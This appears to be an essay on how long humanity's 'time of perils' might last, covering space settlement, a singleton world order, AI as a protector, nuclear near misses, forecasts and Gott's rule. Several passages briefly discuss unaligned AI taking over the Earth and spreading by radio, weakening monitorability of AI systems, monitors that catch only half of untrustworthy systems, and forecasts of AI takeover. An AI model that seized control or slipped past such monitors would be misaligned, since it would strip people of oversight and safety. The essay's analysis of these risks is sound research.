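Ord hopes that humanity will acquire what he calls civilisational virtues. As *High risk, low reward* explains, these include prudence, patience, self-discipline, compassion, fairness and unity. They belong to humanity as a whole, so they could grow even if individual people stayed the same. Similarly, a hospital can become more careful by introducing checklists and second opinions, without hiring more careful doctors.

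Thorstad replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains what would make humanity wiser, why it would happen soon, or how it would reduce the risk enough. Bostrom imagined an optimist who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global dangers. Thorstad finds that hope reasonable but thinks these familiar trends are much too weak to end the time of perils. He then considers how much unity and patience might achieve.

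Unity would stop countries from counting only their own share of the harm from extinction. Thorstad says that many countries have at least 5% of the world's population, so unifying them could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge. Even if the risk itself fell twentyfold, it would still be one in 120 per century, more than 80 times too high.

Thorstad's population figures are wrong, since only India and China have more than 5% of the world's people. The factor is about six for each of them, about 24 for the United States and about 1,500 for New Zealand. More importantly, the factor measures how much decision-makers care about the risk, and the risk need not fall in proportion to their concern. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, producing twenty times as much safety would reduce the risk by only about 60%.

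Unity could also reduce the risk by far more than Thorstad's twentyfold bound. Suppose two rival blocs, each with half of the world's people, are building a weapon that might kill everyone, and neither dares to stop alone. Uniting them would only double the harm that each decision-maker considers, but it would remove the reason to build the weapon. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) lists arms races first among the problems that a single world order could solve. Thorstad is still right that a mechanism is missing, because the countries with the most to gain from uniting may be the ones that trust each other least.

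As for patience, some governments have already appointed commissioners or convened citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations. Thorstad doubts that such reforms could persuade people to make great sacrifices for the distant future, and expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

But people don't need much patience to start reducing the risk, because they benefit from avoiding extinction themselves. At the American value of $10 million per life, removing a risk of one in 1,000 per century is worth about $100 a year to each person. Removing a risk of one in 10,000 is worth $10 a year, and removing a risk of one in ten million is worth one cent. Self-interest could therefore justify much of the reduction in risk. Patience matters most for the last part of the reduction, which humanity would need to complete to last hundreds of millions of years.

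### Settling other worlds

Sagan saw settlements as insurance. How much protection they offer depends on which disasters can spread between worlds. If three self-sufficient worlds each had an independent one-in-six chance of being destroyed in a given century, the chance of losing all three in that century would be 1 in 216. But if there were also a 10% chance of a disaster that spread to every world, the total risk would be at least 10%, however many worlds people settled.

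| Danger | Ord's estimate | How it could reach Mars | Protection from distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 | Almost none could | Very good |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | It couldn't | Very good |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | By spacecraft, over months | Good, unless the settlers are a target |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | With travellers or cargo | Partial |
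| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | As data, within minutes | Poor |

Settling space protects best against the risks that Ord estimates to be smallest. Natural dangers make up less than a thousandth of his estimate of total existential risk. Even if settlement also removed all the risk from natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, about 98% of the total would remain.

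Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth and then be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". That seems right, at least while the settlers share software and equipment with the Earth. He is equally doubtful that settling Mars would protect against disease, but his case there is weaker. A trip to Mars usually takes six months or more, so a crew with an ordinary infection would probably fall ill before landing. A murderous group could get around this by designing a disease with a long incubation period or hiding it in cargo. Distance is therefore a better defence against accidents than against deliberate attacks.

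In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) replies to Thorstad that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they are widely spread. Some settlements might isolate themselves on purpose, and only one needs to survive. But a settlement could safely cut itself off only if it made its own medicines, machines and spare parts. A hostile AI that controlled the Earth could also send spacecraft after it, so isolation within the solar system would protect the settlers only if the AI had no interest in them or couldn't reach them.

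Greater distances give more protection. In *The nutshell kings*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2022) argues that spreading through space is humanity's only viable hope of long-term survival. Nothing can travel faster than light, so a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe that began in one system. Ćirković also attributes resistance to human activity in space partly to a wider turn against the Enlightenment, but his main argument for settlement doesn't depend on that diagnosis.

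The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away. If a hostile fleet travelled to a settlement there at a tenth of the speed of light, a radio warning sent when it left would arrive about 38 years before it. But an AI that spread by radio would travel as fast as the warning, so the settlers would have to be suspicious of messages from home before anything went wrong.

Thorstad's main objection to Ćirković is that such a widespread civilisation is many millennia away. If the risk is one in six per century, humanity has less than a 3% chance of surviving even twenty centuries. Ćirković could be right about what humanity needs to last millions of years, but space settlement would come too late to end the present danger.

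Deudney thinks settling space would increase the danger. His book *Dark Skies* uses geopolitics, the study of how states compete for territory, to predict what would happen if people spread through the solar system. According to a review in The Space Review, he concludes that settlement is in the same category of danger as nuclear war. He would rather people never attempted it, or at least waited several centuries while they improved their habits.

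The competition Deudney fears could begin long before anyone lives on Mars. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle rapid AI progress, the guests discuss a future in which SpaceX gives the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether that lead could break nuclear deterrence. One guest, the researcher Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the capability to break deterrence but refrain from using it. The guests also discuss how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking or strikes on launch sites. The discussion supports Deudney's worry about military competition in space, but it is less relevant to whether settlers would later attack the Earth.

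Delaying settlement would add little risk if settlement protects only against natural dangers. On Ord's figures, a delay of five centuries would then raise humanity's chance of extinction by at most about 0.05 percentage points. The delay would add far more risk if settlement also gave substantial protection against engineered pandemics, so the case for Deudney's delay depends partly on how well quarantine would work.

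### AI as a protector

Thorstad leaves AI out of his paper, but his point about the Martian colonists suggests why people take AI seriously as a way out of the danger. An AI powerful enough to hunt down humans on several planets might also be able to keep them safe if it shared human interests. The inference isn't certain, because a protector must stop every attack and a single failure may be fatal.

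In a comment that *Time of perils* quotes, the researcher Carl Shulman argues more broadly that existential risk will quite likely approach zero "within a few centuries" if civilisation survives. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological threats, and local production would help industry recover from disasters. Aligned AI, whose goals fit with human interests, would block hostile AI. AI police could also enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

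The last of these matters most for the time of perils hypothesis. A detector or barrier might lower the risk for a while, but somebody could later invent a way past it. Shulman's argument requires a system that keeps dealing with new dangers indefinitely.

*Charting the precipice*, by Rethink Priorities, separates out what has to go right after people build an aligned AI:

1. It can deal with the other existential risks, including war between great powers.
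2. It prevents anyone from later building a misaligned AI that threatens humanity.
3. It stays aligned indefinitely, despite tampering or gradual changes in its goals.
4. No bad actor ever controls an AI that simply does what its developers want.
5. No unforeseen danger catches humanity and its AI unprepared.

If each of these five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Rethink Priorities gives no such figures and doesn't insist that every premise is necessary. Some premises may also be correlated, since an AI that could prevent a war between great powers could probably stop a rival AI as well. The first premise alone would be hard to satisfy. If engineered diseases remain easier to make than to stop, the AI would have to prevent people from using them, and people might not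 accept the monitoring this would require.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests a more gradual approach that doesn't start with an all-powerful protector. It recommends speeding up particular uses of AI:

- **Forecasting.** AI systems could warn of new dangers early. If they had a strong record, rivals might also trust the same forecasts.
- **Negotiation.** AI systems could search for agreements that all sides prefer to a race, using private information without revealing it to the other parties.
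- **Verification.** An AI inspector could check whether a country was keeping a treaty without leaking its secrets.
- **Defence.** AI could screen orders for genetic material that might be used to make a virus, detect outbreaks sooner, improve computer security and help researchers align other AI systems.

The wisdom route lacks a mechanism, and these tools would supply part of one. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a future in which people could get a forecast as easily as they now search the web, and the forecast would be as good as a superforecaster's. Better forecasts would make people better informed but not necessarily more cautious. For example, a government that learned it had a 90% chance of winning an arms race might race harder.

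Forethought thinks deliberate effort could bring some of these tools months or even years earlier. Even a few months could matter a great deal if AI drives a century of technological progress in a few years, as Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues it could. If that century of progress took five years, getting a tool three months earlier would be like getting it five years earlier at the ordinary pace. But people and governments would have only five years to adapt to a century's worth of changes.

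The coordination tools that arms control needs most may be the hardest to build. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six technologies, roughly from most to least achievable. The first, help with group discussions, already seems fairly feasible, and the last is confidential monitoring and verification. Forethought also says that nobody can yet provide the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation. Early versions may be good enough for small disputes long before a nuclear power would trust the technology with its secrets.

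### A single world order

Bostrom's more radical proposal is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Such a machine might stay almost unnoticed, intervening only to guarantee security.

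Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. People have moved from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and he expects the trend towards larger organisations to continue. AI could speed this up by giving one group a decisive lead, or by making agreements easier to enforce. But the historical trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, because nation states grew while competing with each other, and a singleton would have no outside competitor.

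A singleton could end arms races and prevent new ones, so it is one of the few proposals that might both reduce risk and keep it low. But independent space colonies within reach of the Earth would undo it, since it would have no authority over them. Settlement works as insurance only if the colonies can survive alone, which also makes them harder to govern. People would have to choose how much independence to give up for security, unless all the worlds shared the same values or rules.

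The main disadvantage is that a bad singleton could be impossible to escape. Today, people can flee a badly run country, learn from better ones or hope that other countries intervene. None of that would help if one bad authority ruled everywhere. Bostrom says that surveillance and mind control might make such an order permanently stable, which would be an existential catastrophe. He suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by allowing a variety of societies within it, but its rulers might later stop allowing them.

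Suppose a singleton had a one-in-five chance of being permanently bad and would otherwise end all existential risk. Forming one would be more dangerous than living through one century with a one-in-six existential risk, but less dangerous than living through two, which carries a total risk of about 31%. Forming a singleton could therefore be better than facing that risk every century. But this comparison treats a permanently bad singleton as no worse than extinction. If people would suffer under it for millions of years, even a small chance of creating one might be too high.

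AI could also concentrate power without anyone planning a world government. Forethought warns that the same tools that help countries cooperate could help a small group plot a coup or AI companies collude against everyone else. They might also help humanity commit itself to a bad choice before it is wise enough to choose well. Forethought still expects some versions of these tools to do more good than harm, because they could help the rest of society organise against such groups, though this depends on who gets them first.

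### Going through the largest risk

Advanced AI is the largest danger on Ord's list, so humanity would have to survive building it before it could provide safety. Suppose building it carries a one-time risk of 10%, Ord's estimate, and the other dangers carry a combined risk of about 9% every century unless AI ends them. Without AI, humanity would have a 39% chance of surviving ten centuries. If AI had a 50% chance of ending the other dangers, humanity's chance of survival would rise to about 63%. Building AI would improve the odds as long as its chance of ending the other dangers was above about 7%.

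This calculation favours AI partly because it assumes that an AI that fails to end the other dangers would not make them worse. Forethought expects very fast progress to bring new weapons of mass destruction, which would increase those dangers. On the same figures, a delay of less than about 57 years would improve humanity's chance of reaching safety if it halved the risk from AI, so the calculation does not show that people should hurry.

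Developers can use a delay well only if they can tell whether their systems are becoming safer. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they expected.

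Poor oversight makes it much harder to choose a protector. Suppose one AI system in ten is untrustworthy, and monitors catch half of those while passing all the trustworthy ones. About one in 19 of the systems that pass would be untrustworthy. Developers could withdraw an ordinary product if they later discovered the mistake, but they might not be able to withdraw an AI that already controlled the world's defences.

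## Evidence on length from Earth's record and from forecasts

None of these ways out has ended the danger yet, so the evidence about how long it will last is indirect. The firmest evidence is about natural risk. Unless people learn to prevent natural disasters, total existential risk after a perilous period can't fall below the natural level.

### The natural baseline

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used humanity's long survival to calculate upper limits on the natural risk of extinction. If the extinction rate is *μ* per year, a species' chance of lasting *t* years is *e*^(−*μt*).

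| Record of survival | Yearly risk with a 1 in 10 chance of that record | Yearly risk with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years, counting an older fossil from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Natural risk is therefore probably below 1 in 870 per century, and almost certainly below 1 in 140, based on the shortest record. Ord's figure of 1 in 2,000 per century is too low to be a firm upper limit, because humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries at that risk. The two-million-year record gives a limit of about 1 in 8,700 per century, but a genus can survive while many of its species die out, as several human species did.

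In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the Earth's age to answer the objection that only survivors can look back, for disasters that would destroy a whole planet. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. They concluded that these disasters strike less than once in a billion years.

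Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer the same objection by modelling how long a species needs before it can study its own past. Suppose natural disasters typically wiped out a human species within 1,000 years. The few that survived long enough to develop science would have done so unusually early, so they would look back on a short history. Humanity's long history is therefore evidence against such a high risk. If science could arise at any time, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two, however long science usually takes to arise.

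The bias is serious only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years. The researchers find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their argument is reasonable, but farming began in several regions within a few thousand years of the last ice age, so the climate may have partly determined the timing.

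Other evidence fits the limits. The highest cited estimate for mammals implies that a typical species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but they don't usually threaten extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

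This evidence doesn't cover dangers that people have created. To argue that human-made risk is greater, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's remark that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the lower figure implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural risk. But 1962 was the worst year, and the same risk spread over the 81 years since 1945 comes to about 1 in 243,000 a year, below both limits for the 200,000-year record. If Kennedy was right, the comparison is good evidence that 1962 was dangerous, but weaker evidence about the whole nuclear age.

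### 81 years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This record is reassuring, but it is consistent with a wide range of risk levels.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of none in 81 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |

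The usual 95% upper limit is therefore about 3.7% a year. There is no useful lower limit, because 81 years of peace would be unsurprising if the risk were practically zero. The record is nearly five times as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 2%, so it should move people towards the lower figure. But someone who first thought 2% much more likely could reasonably still think so.

The limit also applies only to the average yearly risk. If 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of war and every other year carried a 0.1% chance, the chance of avoiding war over the whole period would be about 62%. Survivorship bias is a smaller problem here than for extinction, since most nuclear wars would leave survivors who remembered them.

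Forecasts made during Russia's invasion of Ukraine illustrate why a year without nuclear war is only weak evidence about the level of risk. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collected several from autumn 2022. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, while the forecasting company Good Judgment gave 5%. For a wider nuclear war, the estimates ranged from Samotsvety's 1.6% to the physicist Max Tegmark's 17%. Neither event happened, but even Tegmark's estimate implied an 83% chance of no wider war.

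The record is even less informative about existential risk as a whole. At Ord's estimate of one in six per century, humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving the past 81 years, compared with 99.9% at the sceptical figure of one in 1,000.

### The submarine B-59

There have been no nuclear wars to count, so people often turn to near misses. The most famous was on 27 October 1962, when American ships were hunting B-59, a Soviet submarine with one nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo while practice depth charges exploded around the submerged submarine. Three officers had to agree to fire it, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) names Arkhipov as one of the people without whom there might already have been a global nuclear war.

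The accounts published by the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that collects declassified documents, describe a different scene. B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20–30 metres above it, firing their guns and shining searchlights. Savitsky, who had just climbed to the conning tower, thought that war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

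This version also has weaknesses. Many of the details come from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, and none of the men who confirmed the order saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did see it, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo or his role. He was also trying to defend the Soviet navy's reputation. But he admitted that the captain might have dived by instinct, and that after the dive nobody would have asked whether the planes had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

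In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Sergey Radchenko calls the evidence contradictory oral history. He agrees with another historian that the chance of a nuclear war starting on B-59 was "exceedingly small". The incident probably happened, but the evidence falls well short of showing that a single vote saved the world.

Even a perfect account of the incident would leave the size of the risk uncertain. If Savitsky's order had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a launch, and a launch at sea had a one-in-five chance of starting a general nuclear war, the incident carried a 2% risk of such a war. If the chances were one in a hundred and one in twenty, the risk was 0.05%. The first pair of guesses makes the risk 40 times as large as the second, and the testimony doesn't establish which pair is closer to the truth.

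A long list of near misses can even be mildly reassuring. Suppose there had been 20, each with a one-in-three chance of causing war. The chance of getting through all of them would have been about 0.03%, so the typical near miss must have been much less dangerous than that. With 20 near misses and no war, the 95% upper limit on the average risk per near miss is about 14%. Near misses do show how a war could start. They can also lead people to make the next crisis safer, as when Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

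### From nuclear war to extinction

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* explains that a disaster causes extinction only if it kills almost everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, and leaves any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to adapt while the disaster was unfolding.

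The existential risk from nuclear war is the chance of a war multiplied by the chance that it ends in extinction or permanent collapse. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence only about the first of these. If the chance of war is 1% a year and one war in 1,000 is existential, the risk is about one in 1,000 per century, the same as Ord's estimate. Even at the upper limit of 3.7% a year, it would be only about one in 270. But if one war in 20 were existential, a 1% yearly chance of war would mean an existential risk of about 5% per century.

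### How long earlier dangers have lasted

The record of individual dangers is more useful. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan listed when people invented several dangerous technologies, when they understood the danger and when they began to control it. Three of his examples have since had more than 30 years to develop.

| Danger | Start | Recognition | First controls | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
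| CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | About 1930 | 1974 | A worldwide ban from 1989 | Production nearly over, ozone layer still recovering |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 for the blast, 1983 for nuclear winter | A partial test ban in 1963, large cuts by 1992 | About 12,000 warheads |
| Fossil fuel emissions | 18th century, on an industrial scale | 1960s | A UN convention in 1992 | Emissions close to their highest level ever |

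In the successful case of CFCs, it took about 44 years after they were invented for anyone to notice the danger, but only 15 more for the ban to begin. Even so, scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover only around 2040, and the hole over Antarctica to last until about 2066, more than 130 years after the invention.

Nuclear weapons have been dangerous for 81 years. The number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths from its peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, but the thousands that remain are still enough for a catastrophic war. Radchenko thinks the danger is probably lower than it was in 1962, because both sides now have better communications, more reliable early warning and tighter control over launches. So a danger can shrink a great deal without ending. People have known about the problem with fossil fuels for roughly 60 years and have not yet brought emissions down.

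This is a tiny sample, and the dates depend on what one counts. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and counting his estimate as recognition would add more than 60 years to the delay between recognition and control. CFCs were also a fairly easy case, because industry could replace them. Still, none of the three dangers began and ended within a few decades. If dangers from new technology last about as long, a perilous period of less than a century would be surprisingly short.

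People seem to be recognizing new dangers faster. They needed decades to notice that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, but Sagan and others saw the danger in asteroid deflection soon after engineers proposed it, and researchers warned about advanced AI long before anyone could build it. Control has not sped up in the same way, and the history of fossil fuels shows how long people can take to act on a warning.

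The length of the perilous period also depends on how often new dangers appear. If a new one arrives every 20 years and each lasts 80 years, people will face about four at any time. If they learn to end each danger in 40 years, they will still face about two. Ending each danger sooner may therefore not end the perilous period unless new dangers stop arriving or people learn to control them before they become serious.

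So far there is little sign that old dangers are being resolved faster than new ones appear. Sagan's list had six entries: the three in the table, asteroid deflection, engineered biological weapons and the destruction of other species. Only the CFC problem is close to being solved, and advanced AI has since become a further danger. This count treats all dangers as equal, which would make the trend look worse than it is if the new ones were small. But on Ord's estimates AI is the largest danger, and dealing with it would reduce the total risk far more than ending nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together.

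### What forecasters expect

The most careful attempt to forecast existential risk took place in 2022. As Clancy describes it, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together about 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as biology, nuclear weapons and AI. They answered 59 questions in four stages:

1. They made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in groups of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists, and revised them.
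3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, who debated and revised again.
4. Everyone saw the other groups' arguments and forecasts and could make final changes.

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 or 2030. For some other questions, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Most people spent dozens of hours on the tournament, but the superforecasters and specialists still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median specialist gave 6%. Both are well below Ord's one in six, although his figure also includes catastrophes that leave people alive.

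A single figure for 2100 can't show whether forecasters expect the risk to peak. But participants also estimated, for three dates, the chance of a pandemic that would kill more than 1% of the world's people within five years. We can calculate the average annual risk in each period from Clancy's table of their final answers.

| Forecast | 2022 to 2030 | 2030 to 2050 | 2050 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
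| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pandemic, specialists | 0.15% | 0.36% | 0.05% |
| Natural pandemic, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Natural pandemic, specialists | 0.13% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

In the specialists' answers, the yearly risk from engineered pandemics more than doubles after 2030 and then falls to about a seventh of its peak, which is the pattern of a time of perils. But their figures for natural pandemics also rise and then fall, by about two-thirds, and it is harder to see why natural risk would follow that pattern. Better medicine might explain the fall. It might also be that people don't raise their estimates enough when a question covers more years, which would make later risk look lower than they believe it is. The superforecasters expected almost no fall in engineered risk after 2050. These answers are therefore weak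 evidence for a peak, and they concern disasters far smaller than extinction.

It is too early to score the forecasts about 2100, but some of the others can already be checked. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035, and the median specialist in 2030. These misses are a reason to be cautious about applying either group's 2022 views to AI today, though they don't show that either group is wrong about extinction.

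In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Those who replied may not be typical, and answers varied with the wording of the question. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. More importantly for the time of perils, the researchers weren't asked how long the danger would last if no catastrophe happened.

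### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed much faster. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

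Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November had been less than 4%.

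They then projected the trend in several ways. Most of the simple methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they restricted their main model to cases that matched the new speed-up, its median was February 2027. The methods mostly agree, but several rely on the same estimate from one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

The group has sometimes expected progress sooner than it came. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of its members, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Other forecasters have also brought their dates forward. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that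 many people remain sceptical.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the November forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. They also see a growing gap in AI's abilities between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

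The two groups disagree most directly about whether AI can soon do open-ended research. This may be settled soon, because Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with better models, and we will know in 2027 whether the faster forecasts were right. Their disagreement about society is harder to settle, because a company could automate its own research in 2027 while hospitals, courts and governments took decades to change.

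Slow institutions could make the perilous period longer. Many protections, including new vaccines, safer infrastructure and treaties between rivals, would have to wait for clinical trials or new laws, but some dangers from AI, such as a hostile system taking control of computers, would not. But the practical obstacles that slow hospitals might also slow someone trying to make and spread a virus. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient whatever the pace of AI, which would help in either case.

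Even a perfect forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would give only the start of a danger. Someone who correctly predicted in 1935 that the first atomic bomb would explode in 1945 could not have known from this that thousands of nuclear weapons would be ready for use in 2026. If AI made the world safe within a few years of arriving, an earlier arrival would also mean an earlier end to the danger. But suppose safety depends on institutions that won't be ready until 2060, and powerful AI carries a 1% risk of existential catastrophe in each year before then. The total risk is about 12% if AI arrives in 2047 and about 28% if it arrives in 2027, because people live with the danger for 20 more years.

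## Evidence on length from statistics and the search for other civilisations

Forecasts about AI can change within months. A different approach is to estimate how long humanity will last from its age alone, or from the apparent absence of other civilisations, without considering the details of particular dangers.

### Gott's rule

Gott, the astrophysicist whose estimate Sagan discussed, got his idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls thinking that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the wall during the middle half of its life. If he was, it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. The wall came down 20 years after his visit.

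In 1993 Gott published a general rule with a 95% margin. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) derives it roughly as follows for something *T* years old.

1. If you see it at a random moment, you are equally likely to be at any point in its total lifetime.
2. You therefore have a 95% chance of being neither in the first fortieth of that lifetime nor in the last.
3. If exactly one fortieth has passed, thirty-nine fortieths remain, so it will last another 39*T*.
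4. If exactly thirty-nine fortieths have passed, it will last only another *T*/39.

With 95% confidence, something that has lasted for a time *T* will last between *T*/39 and 39*T* more. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so this rule gives it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

In *Pale Blue Dot*, however, Sagan reports Gott's limits as 12 years and 8 million years. The 12 can't come from humanity's age in years, but it fits a version of the rule that counts births. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom starts from 60 billion births so far and gets a lower limit of 1.5 billion more, which would take about 12 years at recent birth rates. The upper limit from births would be about 18,000 years. BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct* attributes the same range to Gott in 1993. Sagan seems to have paired the lower limit from births with the upper limit from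 years.

Bostrom thinks we should count births because the population has grown so much that a randomly chosen person probably lives late in human history so far. But the choice of what to count greatly affects the result. The birth figures in the table come from Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, which uses a more recent estimate of 117 billion births so far and assumes 132 million more each year.

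| What the rule counts | Total so far | Time left, 50% interval | Time left, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 67,000 to 600,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
| Human births | 117 billion | 295 to 2,659 years | 23 to 35,000 years |
| Years since the first atomic bomb | 81 | 27 to 243 years | 2 to 3,200 years |

Dates based on births also depend on the future population. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) gives civilisation an even chance of lasting about 700 more years if births stay constant. If births halved, it would take twice as long to reach the same total.

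The last row is the most relevant to the time of perils. On Gott's rule, the chance that something lasts more than *D* years in total is *T*/*D*, so the nuclear age has a 41% chance of lasting more than two centuries and an 8% chance of lasting more than ten centuries. A short nuclear age wouldn't necessarily be good news, because it could end with people becoming safe or with everyone dying, and the rule doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. Gott also warns against using his rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin and so aren't observing it at a random time. Similarly, people may be asking about the time of perils because the danger is new.

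### What the rule leaves out

Gott has tested the rule many times. For the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day he published it, the 95% interval had proved right in 295 cases and wrong in 17 by 2007, with one still undecided. This shows that the rule works for a large group of things seen at a random moment, but not that it gives a sensible estimate for one thing that we know more about.

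*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) describes a prisoner who knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and who wakes to find that it has already run for 20. Gott's rule gives the prisoner a one-in-three chance of having at least 40 minutes left, although the prisoner knows that only 10 remain. Caves argues that learning something's age only rules out the lifetimes it has already exceeded, and that everything else in a prediction depends on what you knew before.

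Gott accepts that better data give better estimates. His rule predicted that Bill Clinton would be president for between 3 and 4,953 more days, while the constitution and the records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton served 2,795 more. Gott argues that nobody has such records for other intelligent species, so his rule may be the best we can do for humanity. But we have plenty of other relevant information, including humanity's long survival of natural disasters and the existence of nuclear weapons.

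The choice of interval is also somewhat arbitrary. If nothing is special about the present, humanity has only a 5% chance of being in the middle 5% of its history. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) uses this to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the number of people yet to be born is *not* between 98 and 119 billion. The reasoning is as good as Gott's, but the result is useless because it allows for both extinction tomorrow and an endless future.

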